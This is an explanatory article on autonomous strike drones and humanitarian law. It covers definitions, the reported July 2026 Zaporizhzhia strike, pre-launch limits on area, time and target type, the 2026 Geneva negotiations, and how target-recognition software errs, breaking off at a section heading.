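# Autonomous strike drones, civilians near the target and the decision to abort

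## How an autonomous strike drone carries out an attack

An autonomous strike drone is an armed drone that, once launched, selects and attacks a target without further human action. Many are loitering munitions, drones with a built-in warhead that can circle an area before diving on a target. Autonomous drones appeal to militaries largely because they can keep flying without a radio signal, which an enemy could jam. But there may be nobody watching when the drone attacks. Civilians may have come near the target since launch, the target may have driven away, or an earlier strike may have missed. The drone's response depends on its software and on the limits that people set beforehand.

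### Which drones count as autonomous

*Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, a position paper first published by the International Committee of the Red Cross in October 2025, defines these systems as weapons that "select and engage" one or more targets without human intervention. Several states share this definition. To engage a target is to apply force to it. The weapon selects a target by matching sensor readings to a target profile, which is a stored description such as the outline or radar signature of a type of vehicle. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors pick up heat, shape, movement or radio emissions, and it strikes when those readings match the profile. The weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence. Landmines fit the definition, as do warship guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles.

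The most important consequence is that the people who use such a weapon do not choose, and probably will not know, which object or person will set off the strike, or exactly when and where. Armies have mostly dealt with this by restricting how they use the weapons. According to the ICRC, they now typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always under a supervisor who can intervene. Many of the weapons are stationary. A drone that flies to a village and searches it without a radio link lacks most of those safeguards.

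Governments have been drafting their own definition in Geneva through a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts even if an operator has set the target's parameters, or if a particular use kills nobody. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the version in the July 2026 draft workable and urged states not to narrow it.

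The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The conference ended in November without opening treaty negotiations, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, so the Group's definition binds no one, but it is still the closest there is to an agreed one. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, the chair said the Group meant the test to be what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. He also said that if the people planning an attack have picked out a particular group of targets, such as one formation of vehicles, they have made the selection themselves. If they have named only a category, and the system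 works out which objects in that category to attack, the system is autonomous.

American policy makes much the same distinction. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the Pentagon's definitions depend on the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and little on how advanced the technology is. Sari (2026) compares the American wording with that of the ICRC and the Geneva chair, and all three are based on the same two verbs, "select" and "engage".

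The ICRC's definition excludes lock-on drones, which newspapers often describe as autonomous, because a person has already chosen the target. The pilot watches the video, picks out a particular tank and marks it, and software then holds the aim through the last stretch of flight even if jamming cuts the picture. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua calls this "last mile" guidance. The ICRC also excludes automatic navigation. Lock-on drones are common. A reporter's account in the AI Incident Database, based on 18 months of visits to Ukrainian manufacturers, test ranges and frontline units, describes drones that automate parts of an attack as a routine part of the war, many of them running on cheap off-the-shelf computers. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukraine has made significant progress on this kind of partial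 autonomy, while people still oversee the decision to engage.

The two kinds of drone can look identical from the ground. They may carry the same camera and computer, and both may fly the last kilometre with no link. The boundary between them can also shift with the software. For example, a lock-on drone might lose its tank behind a row of trees and then pick up a tractor that nobody chose. A US Senate bill on GovInfo would class a weapon as semi-autonomous if it "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has already selected. This drone might pass that test, since its makers never intended it to switch targets. In Geneva the test would be whether the drone was capable of switching, and it could well be.

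### From launch to damage assessment

An engagement is a sequence of actions that ends in an attack. The armed forces call it the "detect-to-engage" sequence or the "kill chain", as the Washington think tank CNAS (2021) explains. Automation can take over one step or all of them.

In a hypothetical attack, a reconnaissance crew sees a radar vehicle in a yard at the edge of a village, 40 m from a house. Twenty minutes later, their army sends an autonomous strike drone to destroy it. The drone flies at 30 m/s, a little over 100 km/h, and can recognise a person from 200 m. The vehicle is one of the clearest kinds of target, since the ICRC counts military radars among the objects that are military "by nature", unlike a bus or a barn that soldiers are using. The difficulties come from the nearby house, anyone who may be in the yard, and the 20 minutes between the sighting and the launch.

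| Stage | What happens | What a person can change with a working link | What a person can change without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | People load the target profile, fix the mission limits and release the drone | Everything, including whether to launch | Everything, including whether to launch |
| Travel | The drone flies to the search area | The route and the destination; a person can also recall the drone | Nothing; only limits set before launch apply |
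| Search | Sensors scan the area for objects | The area, the time allowed and the types of target | Nothing |
| Identification | Software compares each object with the target profile | Whether a match leads to an attack | Nothing |
| Final approach | The drone dives on the matched object | Whether to abort, if enough seconds remain | Nothing; only an abort rule in the software can end the attack |
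| Impact | The warhead explodes | Nothing | Nothing |
| Assessment | People check what the strike hit and what else it harmed | Whether to strike again | Whether to strike again, once another source has shown the result |

The right-hand column is nearly empty between launch and assessment, which is why lawyers argue about when the attack begins. On one view it begins only when an object triggers the strike. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, after which the system needs no further human intervention to select and engage targets. Its main argument is that the law requires humans to assess whether an attack is lawful, and with these weapons they can do so only before activation. It also cites the rules on landmines, several of which apply as soon as someone lays the mine. If the ICRC is right, the commander in the radar case has to judge in advance every strike the drone might carry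 out, across the whole search area and for as long as it is active.

Activation can happen at launch or later in the flight. A pilot may fly the drone most of the way by radio and hand over to the software near the village. The pilot can then still see the yard, or at least the road to it, before giving up control. An army that expects jamming along the whole route has to hand over at the launch site. By then the sighting is already 20 minutes old, and every 10 km of flight adds another five and a half minutes.

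During travel, the drone may steer by satellite navigation or by comparing the ground below with stored pictures of the terrain. It is an autonomous weapon because it searches for and identifies targets, not because it navigates this way. In practice, search and identification happen together. The sensors register an object, the software measures how closely it resembles the target profile, and a close enough resemblance counts as a match. A match shows only that the object looks like a radar vehicle. It gives no information about the house, and software that looks only for radar vehicles will not register a child in the yard.

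The drone in the example can recognise people, but it has little time to do so. At 30 m/s, it covers the last 200 m in 6.7 seconds. For an abort, the camera has to register the person, the software has to classify what the camera sees, and the drone has to turn away from both the yard and the house within that time. With a link, a supervisor would have the same 6.7 seconds, minus any delay in the video signal.

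Impact usually destroys a loitering munition, and with it the best evidence of what happened. Unless the drone sent pictures until the end, the people who launched it need a second drone, a satellite or somebody on the ground to find out whether they hit the radar vehicle. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that attacks without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, so investigators have little evidence for checking whether the attack was lawful. Wreckage can provide some of the missing evidence, as it did in Zaporizhzhia.

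### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone, a small winged model called a Molniya, was flying in a group of about six.

Public information about the attack comes mostly from a *New York Times* article of 24 August, which relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. Two independent Russian outlets summarised it at length, in Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). According to the investigators' reconstruction, an operator programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station, and it could hold its course using terrain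 images stored in its memory. On the final stretch, software trained to recognise propane tanks was to pick the exact point of attack. The drone failed to get round a building beside the station and exploded there before reaching the tanks. The accounts differ slightly on what killed the three people. The Insider attributes the deaths to the blast, while a Norwegian agency report, Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), describes a crash into a wall and deaths from the wreckage.

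The investigators found that the drones carried cameras but no antenna for contact with an operator, and that none of the group was transmitting radio signals. This is good evidence that no pilot was steering them by radio, but weak evidence that the drones chose their own targets, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either.

The investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin inside the wreckage. This small civilian computer costs a few hundred dollars and is popular in robotics. According to The Insider, Nvidia confirmed the identification from photographs and said that it does not sell the part in Russia but cannot trace what resellers do with it. The module is powerful enough to recognise objects in video, but its presence does not prove that the drone used it for that purpose. It could equally be used to navigate by terrain images, and Ukrainian intelligence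 has found the same module in a Russian cruise missile.

The claim that the drone selected its own target therefore rests mainly on the software. The module's contents were unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts who read them said the code showed which kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack. This evidence is much more specific than a missing antenna, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. The *Times* reporters saw the wreckage of two Molniyas and photographed the module in each, but Meduza points out that their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Because that drone hit a building, nobody saw it select a tank, and investigators inferred what it was looking for from its destination and its training.

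Other reports fit the account. Meduza adds that Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the strike, with a camera and a computer but no antenna, and that Ukrainian officials date the Russian tests over Zaporizhzhia to May. *Russia Is Using Autonomous "Molniya" Drones with AI on a Mass Scale in Zaporizhzhia* (Kostenko, 2026), a Ukrainian-language news story, relayed the same claim from a commentator known as "Flash" on 3 July, three days before the deaths. All of this comes from one side of the war, and some of it probably comes from the same people. The physical finds make it credible that the drone flew without a pilot and carried software for selecting targets, but it is less certain that this software was guiding the drone in the seconds before it hit the building.

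If the reconstruction is right, the drone meets the Geneva definition. One could argue that it doesn't, because a person chose the petrol station and so selected the tanks there as a specific group of targets. But the chair's explanation suggests that the definition applies, since the operator supplied a place and a category, propane tanks, and left the software to find an object in that category.

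Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the press that the Zaporizhzhia attack was the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports experts' broader belief that these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Colonel Serhiy Minayev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defence, went further and said that machines now make decisions about strikes, dev.ua reported. The ICRC objects to such language because a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The Zaporizhzhia attack supports this objection, since somebody chose a petrol station in the city as the destination. The three people died because the drone could not fly round a building, and nothing in the published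 account suggests that the software mistook them for a target.

### Earlier reports from Libya and Chasiv Yar

Reports of autonomous drones attacking people predate the Zaporizhzhia strike. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that drones had hunted retreating soldiers loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar during fighting there in 2020. The Panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, and wrote that such weapons had been ready to attack without a data connection to an operator. It described what the weapon could do and where it was in use, but did not document a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 selected its own target, or identify anyone who died in one. Journalists have still often presented the passage as an account of the first killing by an autonomous drone, and the ICRC cites it in a note on the spread of offensive autonomous weapons. The manufacturer's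 chief executive later denied that the drone could attack without an operator's command.

A more explicit claim concerns Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine. According to Small Wars Journal, around the middle of 2024 ten Ukrainian drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers with no human input into the final decision. Their makers called this "Terminator mode". The only source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He described the test to *New Scientist* at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy in London, and Ars Technica reported the claim, with the caution "if true", in *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Kokhanovskyy was in a position to know, but he sells drones and spoke two years after the event, and Kyiv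 has not confirmed his account.

Ukraine's official position makes confirmation unlikely. Small Wars Journal reports that the government does not acknowledge having weapons that select and engage targets without a person, and that it prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. Ukrainian officials' statements have become harder to reconcile with that position. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in the summer of 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests.

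Zaporizhzhia is the best documented of the three cases, because the victims were named and reporters could photograph the hardware. The Libya case is described in an official UN document, but the document doesn't go as far as the claim people usually base on it. The Chasiv Yar report states exactly what the other two cases leave open, but its only source is one witness with a stake in the matter.

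### The rules that apply to every strike

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous strike drones, but international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to them as it does to other weapons. Three of its rules govern the choice and conduct of an attack. The main written source of these rules is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives and combatants, never on civilians (Articles 48, 51 and 52 of the Protocol). Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage (Articles 51 and 57). The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful (Article 57).

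Several major military powers have never joined the Protocol. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but did not ratify it, and Israel, India and Türkiye did not sign. The rules apply to them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Customary law arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. The ICRC's study of customary law lists distinction under Rules 1 and 7, proportionality under Rule 14 and precautions under Rules 15 to 21.

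States outside the Protocol do not always accept that its detailed wording has become customary law. When the Geneva group was about to adopt its report in September 2026, Türkiye said that it was not a party and that its agreement did not mean the report's wording reflected settled customary law, according to the United Nations transcript. The Protocol applies to the strike on Zaporizhzhia regardless of this question, since Russia and Ukraine are both parties.

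## Limits set before launch on place, time and type of target

Distinction, proportionality and precautions require a judgement about a particular attack, but a person who launches an autonomous strike drone does not know exactly what it will attack. Without a radio link, people can protect civilians mainly through the limits they set before take-off on the mission's area, time, target types and number of strikes.

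If the attack begins at activation, as the ICRC holds, the user must judge in advance that every strike the drone might carry out would be lawful. Nobody could honestly make that judgment about a drone free to roam over a province for an afternoon. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the strict limits the ICRC proposes are the conditions under which a user could realistically make this assessment.

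### How each limit narrows the drone's task

The area matters most when the target can move. In the radar case, if the launch site is 10 km away, the sighting is almost 26 minutes old when the drone arrives. A vehicle that left at 40 km/h straight after the sighting could be 17 km away by then, so a commander who wants to be sure of catching it would have to set a circle of about 900 km². A commander who wants the vehicle only if it is still in the yard can set a circle with a radius of 200 m, or about an eighth of a square kilometre. The crew can look at every building in the small circle but not in the large one, which may contain dozens of villages.

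A Swedish trial in 2026 combined this kind of boundary with target selection by software. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone picked its own target and bombed it successfully, but relied on a map that a human had drawn. The trial is good evidence that a drone can select a target within a plan made by people. It is much weaker evidence about restraint, because a successful hit doesn't show what the drone would have done if the best match had been just outside the map, or if somebody had been standing next to the target.

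A time limit caps how old a person's last view of the yard can be when the drone strikes. If the picture is 26 minutes old when the drone arrives and the drone may circle for half an hour, it could strike based on a picture taken 56 minutes earlier. A yard that was empty during school hours may have children in it by then. With a two-minute limit, the picture is never more than 28 minutes old.

Together, the limits on area and time also restrict how many objects the drone examines, and therefore how many chances it has to mistake one for a target. Suppose it scans a strip 400 m wide while flying at 30 m/s. In half an hour it covers 54 km and examines almost 22 km². If each square kilometre contains ten farm and delivery vehicles, and the software mistakes one in a thousand of these for a radar vehicle, the expected number of wrong matches is 22 × 10 × 0.001 = 0.22. About one mission in five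 would therefore produce at least one wrong match. Inside the 200 m circle, the same invented figures give about one mission in 800.

The target type decides which objects can trigger a strike. A profile for "military vehicles" might match an old army lorry that a farmer has bought. The Harpy, a loitering munition made by the Israeli company IAI, uses a narrower profile based on radar signals, which are more distinctive. Sari describes how its users can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives when it finds a match. It breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. The farmer's lorry cannot trigger it, but this profile would not protect people in the house 40 m from the yard, because a radar's signal is the same whether or not civilians live nearby.

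A loitering munition has one warhead, so the number of strikes usually equals the number of drones launched. A commander might send four drones after one radar vehicle to be sure of a hit. If the drones cannot exchange messages and the first one succeeds, the other three will keep searching for something else that fits the profile, or dive on the wreck while neighbours try to help the injured. Launching one drone and waiting for the result lets people decide whether to strike again.

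The ICRC also wants to limit the situations in which armies use these weapons, for example to places where there are no civilians or civilian objects. Armies would then not rely on software to weigh civilian lives against a radar, which is the judgement it is least able to make. This is the limit that would rule out the launch in the radar case, even if the family has left, because the house is a civilian object. The commander would have to wait for the vehicle to drive into open country, or use another weapon.

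### Whether people can settle everything at activation

Sari thinks the ICRC asks for these judgements too early. The duty to verify a target concerns the particular object the weapon will hit. A person can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, he writes, without knowing whether the thing a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. At activation there is no particular object to verify yet. Proportionality has the same problem, because both the civilian harm and the military advantage depend on which object the drone attacks and where.

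Sari has two further objections. The ICRC allows machines to do technical tasks and reserves legal determinations for humans, but a drone that gathers sensor readings and checks them against a profile is already carrying out part of the legal duty to verify. The ICRC also accepts that attackers must keep gathering information while an attack is under way. If the attack begins at activation and no person has a link to the drone, only the drone can gather that information. He argues that the ICRC's position, followed strictly, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a result the ICRC does not accept.

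This is a strong argument against the idea that people can finish the legal work before launch, but a weaker one against strict limits. Such limits are useful on either view, and the tighter they are, the less Sari and the ICRC differ in practice. If the drone may search only the 200 m circle, the commander has a recent sighting of one vehicle and has looked at the buildings around it, so the drone only has to confirm that the vehicle is still there and that nobody has walked into the yard. If it may search 900 km², any radar vehicle might trigger the strike, and the drone has to do almost all the verification itself.

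### The UN expert group's text

The Geneva expert group's December 2025 draft said states should ensure that those responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. It also said the system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Another measure would have kept the weapon within a defined perimeter and restricted it to military objects. Under these limits, the radar drone could search the yard again from another angle, but could not widen its own search circle after finding the yard empty.

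The elements that the Group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 preserve part of this list. The restriction to military targets had disappeared by July, as the ICRC complained in August. The chair did not mention restoring it when he presented his main changes on 3 September, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He did announce that he had removed a paragraph of the December draft under which states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded to them like treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that already exist. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the deletion.

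The limits on target types, duration and scope appear to have survived. The Group had already agreed on them in its 2023 report, which called on states to limit all three, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. On 3 September the chair described one provision as essentially the language of that report, clarified to make it operational, which fits these limits well. The rule against a system changing its own mission also seems to have remained. Just before the adoption, Türkiye said it understood the text still to allow autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye added that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

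The phrase "human judgement and control", used in December, had become "control and human judgment" in the draft by September. According to the United Nations transcript, Greece told the meeting that it preferred the original but could support the new version, because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

The December draft sets no maximum area or time. It comes closest to a hard limit in prohibiting the use of these weapons if their effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC urged states in August to keep that prohibition. A commander who sends the radar drone into 900 km² of villages and farmland would have trouble meeting that test, while one who confines it to the yard and the surrounding buildings could at least argue that the attack meets it. In cases between these two, each army would apply its own judgement.

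The final definition also makes limits harder to draw up, because it covers weapons and technological components "operating together", where earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors and weapons, the combination that identifies and attacks a target can change with the circumstances, and people may not be able to determine it in advance. Read broadly, the definition might treat a reconnaissance drone that sends sightings to the strike drone as part of the weapon, and those who set the limits would then have to consider what the reconnaissance drone can see and how reliably.

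### The ICRC's two extra restrictions

The ICRC supported the Group's text as a basis for negotiations but proposed two additions in its August 2026 working paper. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover systems that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" can trigger, and systems whose target profile represents people. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

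The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law, which protects wounded or surrendering fighters as well as civilians. It is also concerned about risks beyond the battlefield. Police forces might acquire the weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Armed groups or criminals might modify and misuse them.

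In the radar case, the ban would still allow a strike on the vehicle while soldiers are inside it, because the vehicle triggers the attack. The drone could also still recognise people in order to turn away from them. But the ban would forbid loading a profile for soldiers and sending the drone to hunt the radar's crew after they have run into the trees. The ban would also have made the reported test at Chasiv Yar illegal, if it happened as described, because Ukrainian drones searched for and killed Russian soldiers.

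The restriction to objects that are military by nature addresses a different risk, that a target's status changes after people set the limits. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to ordinary service. A commander may correctly list the bus as a target in the morning, but by the afternoon it may be carrying civilians again. A radar vehicle is much less likely to become civilian between launch and impact.

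If the Ukrainian reconstruction is right, the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was searching for propane tanks at a petrol station. The proposed restriction to targets that are military by nature would then have ruled out the mission before launch, because the tanks would have been military by use at most, even if soldiers had been buying fuel there. The proposed ban on targeting people would have made no difference, since nothing suggests that the software had selected the victims as targets.

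### American and Ukrainian policy

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapon systems. CNAS (2023) published the January 2023 version with comments by its experts. The directive covers the design, testing and use of these weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The people who command or operate a system must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. The system must also complete an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. A system that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

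In the radar case, this clause makes clear what happens when the limits are reached. If the drone has a link and does not find the vehicle in time, the operator can extend the search or send the drone elsewhere. If it has no link, it has to stop, because there is no operator to consult. The weakness is that the clause depends on the commander's intentions. A drone that searches 900 km² for an hour complies as long as the commander intended that. The directive does not ban targeting people or list permitted objects. It relies more on senior officials, who must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Paul Scharre, the director of studies at CNAS, said that an addition in the 2023 version put in place the "bureaucratic machinery" to support this review.

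The 2023 version appears to still be in force. Sari cites it in a working paper that also quotes a Geneva draft from June 2026.

Ukraine's stated policy is harder to interpret. Small Wars Journal reported that it bans AI in the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, the ban would cover the lock-on guidance that Ukrainian units use routinely, so it presumably bars AI only from deciding to attack and lets software steer. If a person approves each attack, the size of the search area matters much less. A pilot could mark the radar vehicle on the screen and let the software hold the aim through the jamming, but an army could not send a drone to search the yard on its own.

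The international texts and the American directive differ most over target types and legal force.

| | UN expert group, September 2026 | ICRC proposals | US Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area and time | States should limit both, with no figures | Strict limits on both | Whatever the commander and operator intend |
| Types of object | States should limit them; the restriction to military objects had gone by July | Only objects that are military by nature | No fixed list |
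| People as targets | No specific ban | Banned | No specific ban |
| When the drone cannot keep to the limits | It should not change its own mission without a person | The user should not launch unless every possible strike would be lawful | It must end the engagement or obtain operator input |
| Legal force | None so far | None unless states adopt them | Binding inside the Pentagon, which can revise it |

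### The November 2026 Review Conference

States had a chance to turn the Group's elements into law at the Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

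The United States preferred voluntary norms. A Reuters report in ThePrint said in March that both the United States and Russia opposed new binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient. Russia gave fuller reasons at the preparatory meeting in September. According to the United Nations transcript, it saw no convincing argument for more restrictions, wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control, and said that autonomous weapons could bring large humanitarian benefits. In November it also raised procedural objections.

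Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They argued that governments wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria had warned in September that separate national interpretations could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument, although Jurist says the figure includes states that were only open to negotiating one.

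Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a further delay in banning weapons that target people.

Existing law already applies to the radar case, as Russia and the United States say. But one army could read the duty of precautions as requiring the 200 m circle while another sends the same drone into 900 km², and both could claim to have complied. The two ICRC proposals would leave much less room for such differences, at least over what the drone may attack. That also gives a state that expects to use these weapons widely a reason to resist the proposals.

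### Whether strict limits make the drone useless

Armies want autonomous drones mainly for places where jamming cuts the radio link, and people live in many of those places. One objection to strict limits is that they allow the drones at sea and on empty ground but forbid them in a village where the commander has no other way to reach a radar, which may be helping the enemy shoot down aircraft. An enemy who knows that the drones avoid civilians could also park every radar next to a house, although the law forbids using civilians as a shield.

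Sari considers three ways to handle the judgements that remain after activation. Returning control to a person slows the attack and defeats the purpose of autonomy, and it may be impossible if the drone is jammed. Letting the drone judge proportionality itself is widely agreed to be beyond current systems. Programming it to abort whenever such a judgement is needed is technically the easiest option, but it would then have to abort even when the only expected harm is to civilian property. In the radar case, the drone would abort the attack when it reached the yard and detected the house.

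Even the most restrictive proposals permit attacks on many of the targets for which armies want these weapons. Radars, tanks and warships are military by nature, and armies can already send the Harpy after radars whose location they do not know. Commanders can also regain some freedom by getting more recent information. If the link works for most of the route, a pilot can keep control until the drone is 3 km from the yard, 100 seconds before it arrives. On arrival, the last human look at the yard would be less than two minutes old, compared with almost 26 minutes if the army hands over control at the launch site.

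A harder version of the objection compares the drone with artillery. A gun crew could fire at the yard on the same 20-minute-old sighting, and a shell cannot turn away from a child. Critics could argue that if the law allows the shell after a careful assessment, it should also allow a drone that can at least recognise people. But a shell lands where somebody aimed it, unless it goes astray, while the drone might find a matching target beside a house that nobody has looked at. Limiting the drone to a 200 m circle removes most of this difference, because people can assess the expected damage to the house before launch, as they would for a shell. The drone then has to deal only with what has changed since that assessment.

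The objection is therefore weak against limits on area, time and target type, which restrict the commander little when the target is a known vehicle in a known yard. It is stronger against a rule that there must be no civilians or civilian property nearby, because this is stricter than the law on other weapons and would forbid some attacks that a careful commander could justify. The best reason for the stricter rule is that the drone cannot repeat the commander's assessment when it arrives. If a family has come home in the meantime, the drone may detect people in the yard, but it cannot reliably decide whether destroying the radar is worth their lives.

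## Identifying the target, and what to do when it cannot be found

If the commander in the radar case confines the drone to the 200 m circle, people can make most of the difficult judgements before launch. The drone still has to determine on arrival whether the radar vehicle is in the yard. It may overlook a vehicle that is there, in which case the army usually loses only a drone, but it may also mistake something else for the vehicle, which may kill people who have nothing to do with the radar. If the vehicle has driven away, the drone has no target but is still circling a village with a live warhead.

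### How software matches an object to a target profile

Cruise missiles have recognised their targets automatically for decades. TWZ's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* describes how a system on the American Tomahawk missile scans the ground below and compares it with images that planners stored before launch. Missiles of this kind look for one specific target in one area, and abort if the match is too poor. The method works well for a bridge or a command post, but is much less useful against a vehicle, which could be in front of any background.

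To find a vehicle, the software has to recognise a type of object wherever it stands. Developers train it on large numbers of example images, many of them simulated. In flight, it picks out the objects in each video frame, compares their features with what it learned in training, and scores how closely each one resembles the target type. Other weapons do the same with other sensor data. The Harpy compares radar signals. LOCAAS, a cancelled US loitering munition, used a laser to measure the three-dimensional shape of vehicles and compared it with stored shapes.

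The confidence threshold is the score an object must reach before the software treats it as a match. If the threshold is 0.9 and a vehicle in the yard scores 0.83, the drone does not attack. People set this number and can adjust it to the war they are fighting. TWZ describes a hypothetical army in a desperate fight setting it low to get as many attacks as possible, while another, under pressure to spare civilians, sets it high. One army could therefore use a drone fairly carefully while another used the same drone recklessly, and nobody on the ground could tell which by looking at it. According to the article, some horrific errors should be expected even at the strictest practical setting, but human operators also make them and may be less reliable.

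The share of matches scoring 0.9 that are radar vehicles depends partly on how many other vehicles are nearby, so it need not be nine in ten. The score also doesn't show whose vehicle it is. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that searches for the utility trucks enemy soldiers have taken over. Similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger it, even though the software would have recognised the trucks correctly. Similarly, the drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike was reportedly searching for propane tanks, and a perfect match would still have led it to a petrol station.

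### Smoke, decoys, damage and unfamiliar scenery

Smoke hides part of a vehicle's outline, so the score falls and the drone will probably pass over it, which is a fairly harmless military failure. Smoke is more dangerous if the army has lowered the threshold to allow for it, because a half-hidden farm lorry may then score high enough to count as a target. Darkness and bad weather cause similar problems. The ICRC argues that users must understand how the sensors and software perform in such conditions to judge whether an attack will be lawful, just as the user of a laser-guided bomb must know how a smokescreen affects the laser.

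Decoys cause the opposite error. A wooden or inflatable radar vehicle may score as high as a real one, and an enemy can easily put it next to a house. Destroying it brings almost no military advantage to weigh against the deaths of people nearby. A rarer type of drone, which Israel pioneered, carries both a camera and a sensor for radar signals, according to TWZ. If such a drone attacked only when both sensors detected a radar, an inflatable vehicle alone would not trigger an attack. But the drone would also not attack a real radar that the crew had switched off.

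Damage can cause either kind of error. A vehicle that has lost its antenna may no longer match the profile, while a burnt-out one may still match it well. Striking a wreck is wasteful, and a wreck is normally not a military objective under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, because destroying it offers no definite military advantage. TWZ suggests that future drones could tell working vehicles from destroyed ones by checking whether they move. That might help with tanks on a road, but a radar vehicle often stands still while it works.

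Unfamiliar scenery is harder to prepare for than deliberate deception because nobody is trying to cause the error. Software trained on vehicles in open fields may do badly in a village full of hay bales, scaffolding and snow. A lorry with a folded crane may look more like a radar vehicle than like any of the harmless examples the developers included. Testing will not reveal the problem unless the testers include such objects too.

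An error rate measured on a test range is probably a best case. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime, because the enemy will try to deceive, jam or hack them.

### The duty to verify and the rule on doubt

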